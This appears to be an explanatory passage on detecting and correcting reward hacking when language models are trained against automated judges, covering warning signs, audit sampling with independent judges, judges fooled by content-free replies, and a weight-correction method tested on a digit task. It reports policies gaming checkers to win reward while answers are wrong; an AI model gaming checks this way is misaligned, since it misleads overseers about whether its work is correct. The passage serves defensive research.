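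Some exploits are visible during training. The signs in the cases above were a sudden jump in reward, a sharp fall in response length, a surge in KL divergence and the same reply to unrelated questions. These signs aren't dependable, because Huang and colleagues' policy sometimes produced very long garbled text instead of short replies, and a subtle exploit may cause no sudden change. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record isn't enough to determine whether accepted answers are correct, so someone has to check a sample of them.

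Scoring 1,000 answers with an independent judge, as Huang and colleagues did, is enough to detect fairly small problems. If the training judge accepts and the independent judge rejects 3% of all answers, the sample will contain about 30 such answers, give or take 5 or 6. Auditing 1,000 answers after every tenth batch of 8,192 would add about one judgement for every 82 made in training. With a hybrid checker, auditing the answers that only the judge accepted is more efficient, since the exploits are among them.

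The auditor must not share the training judge's weaknesses. GPT-4o detected the exploits in Huang and colleagues' runs, but it accepted 14.6% of Zhao and colleagues' content-free replies, and it accepted one of them more than half the time on school mathematics. A developer should therefore test the auditor on deceptive answers too, and have people check some of its verdicts.

Audit results can also be used to correct the policy directly. Moya and colleagues compute a weight change that makes known exploits less likely, remove the part that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and apply the rest. They tested this on a small language model that replaces digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of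 the answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

These audits were frequent, and they were always right because a program could check the task exactly. If a judge accepts half of a batch of 8,192 answers, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers takes 1,024 reliable labels per batch. It would take fewer labels to audit less often, stop training when the two scores diverge, return to the last good checkpoint and add the new exploits to the judge's training data as negatives. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested how many rounds of this a judge would need before a policy stopped finding new exploits.
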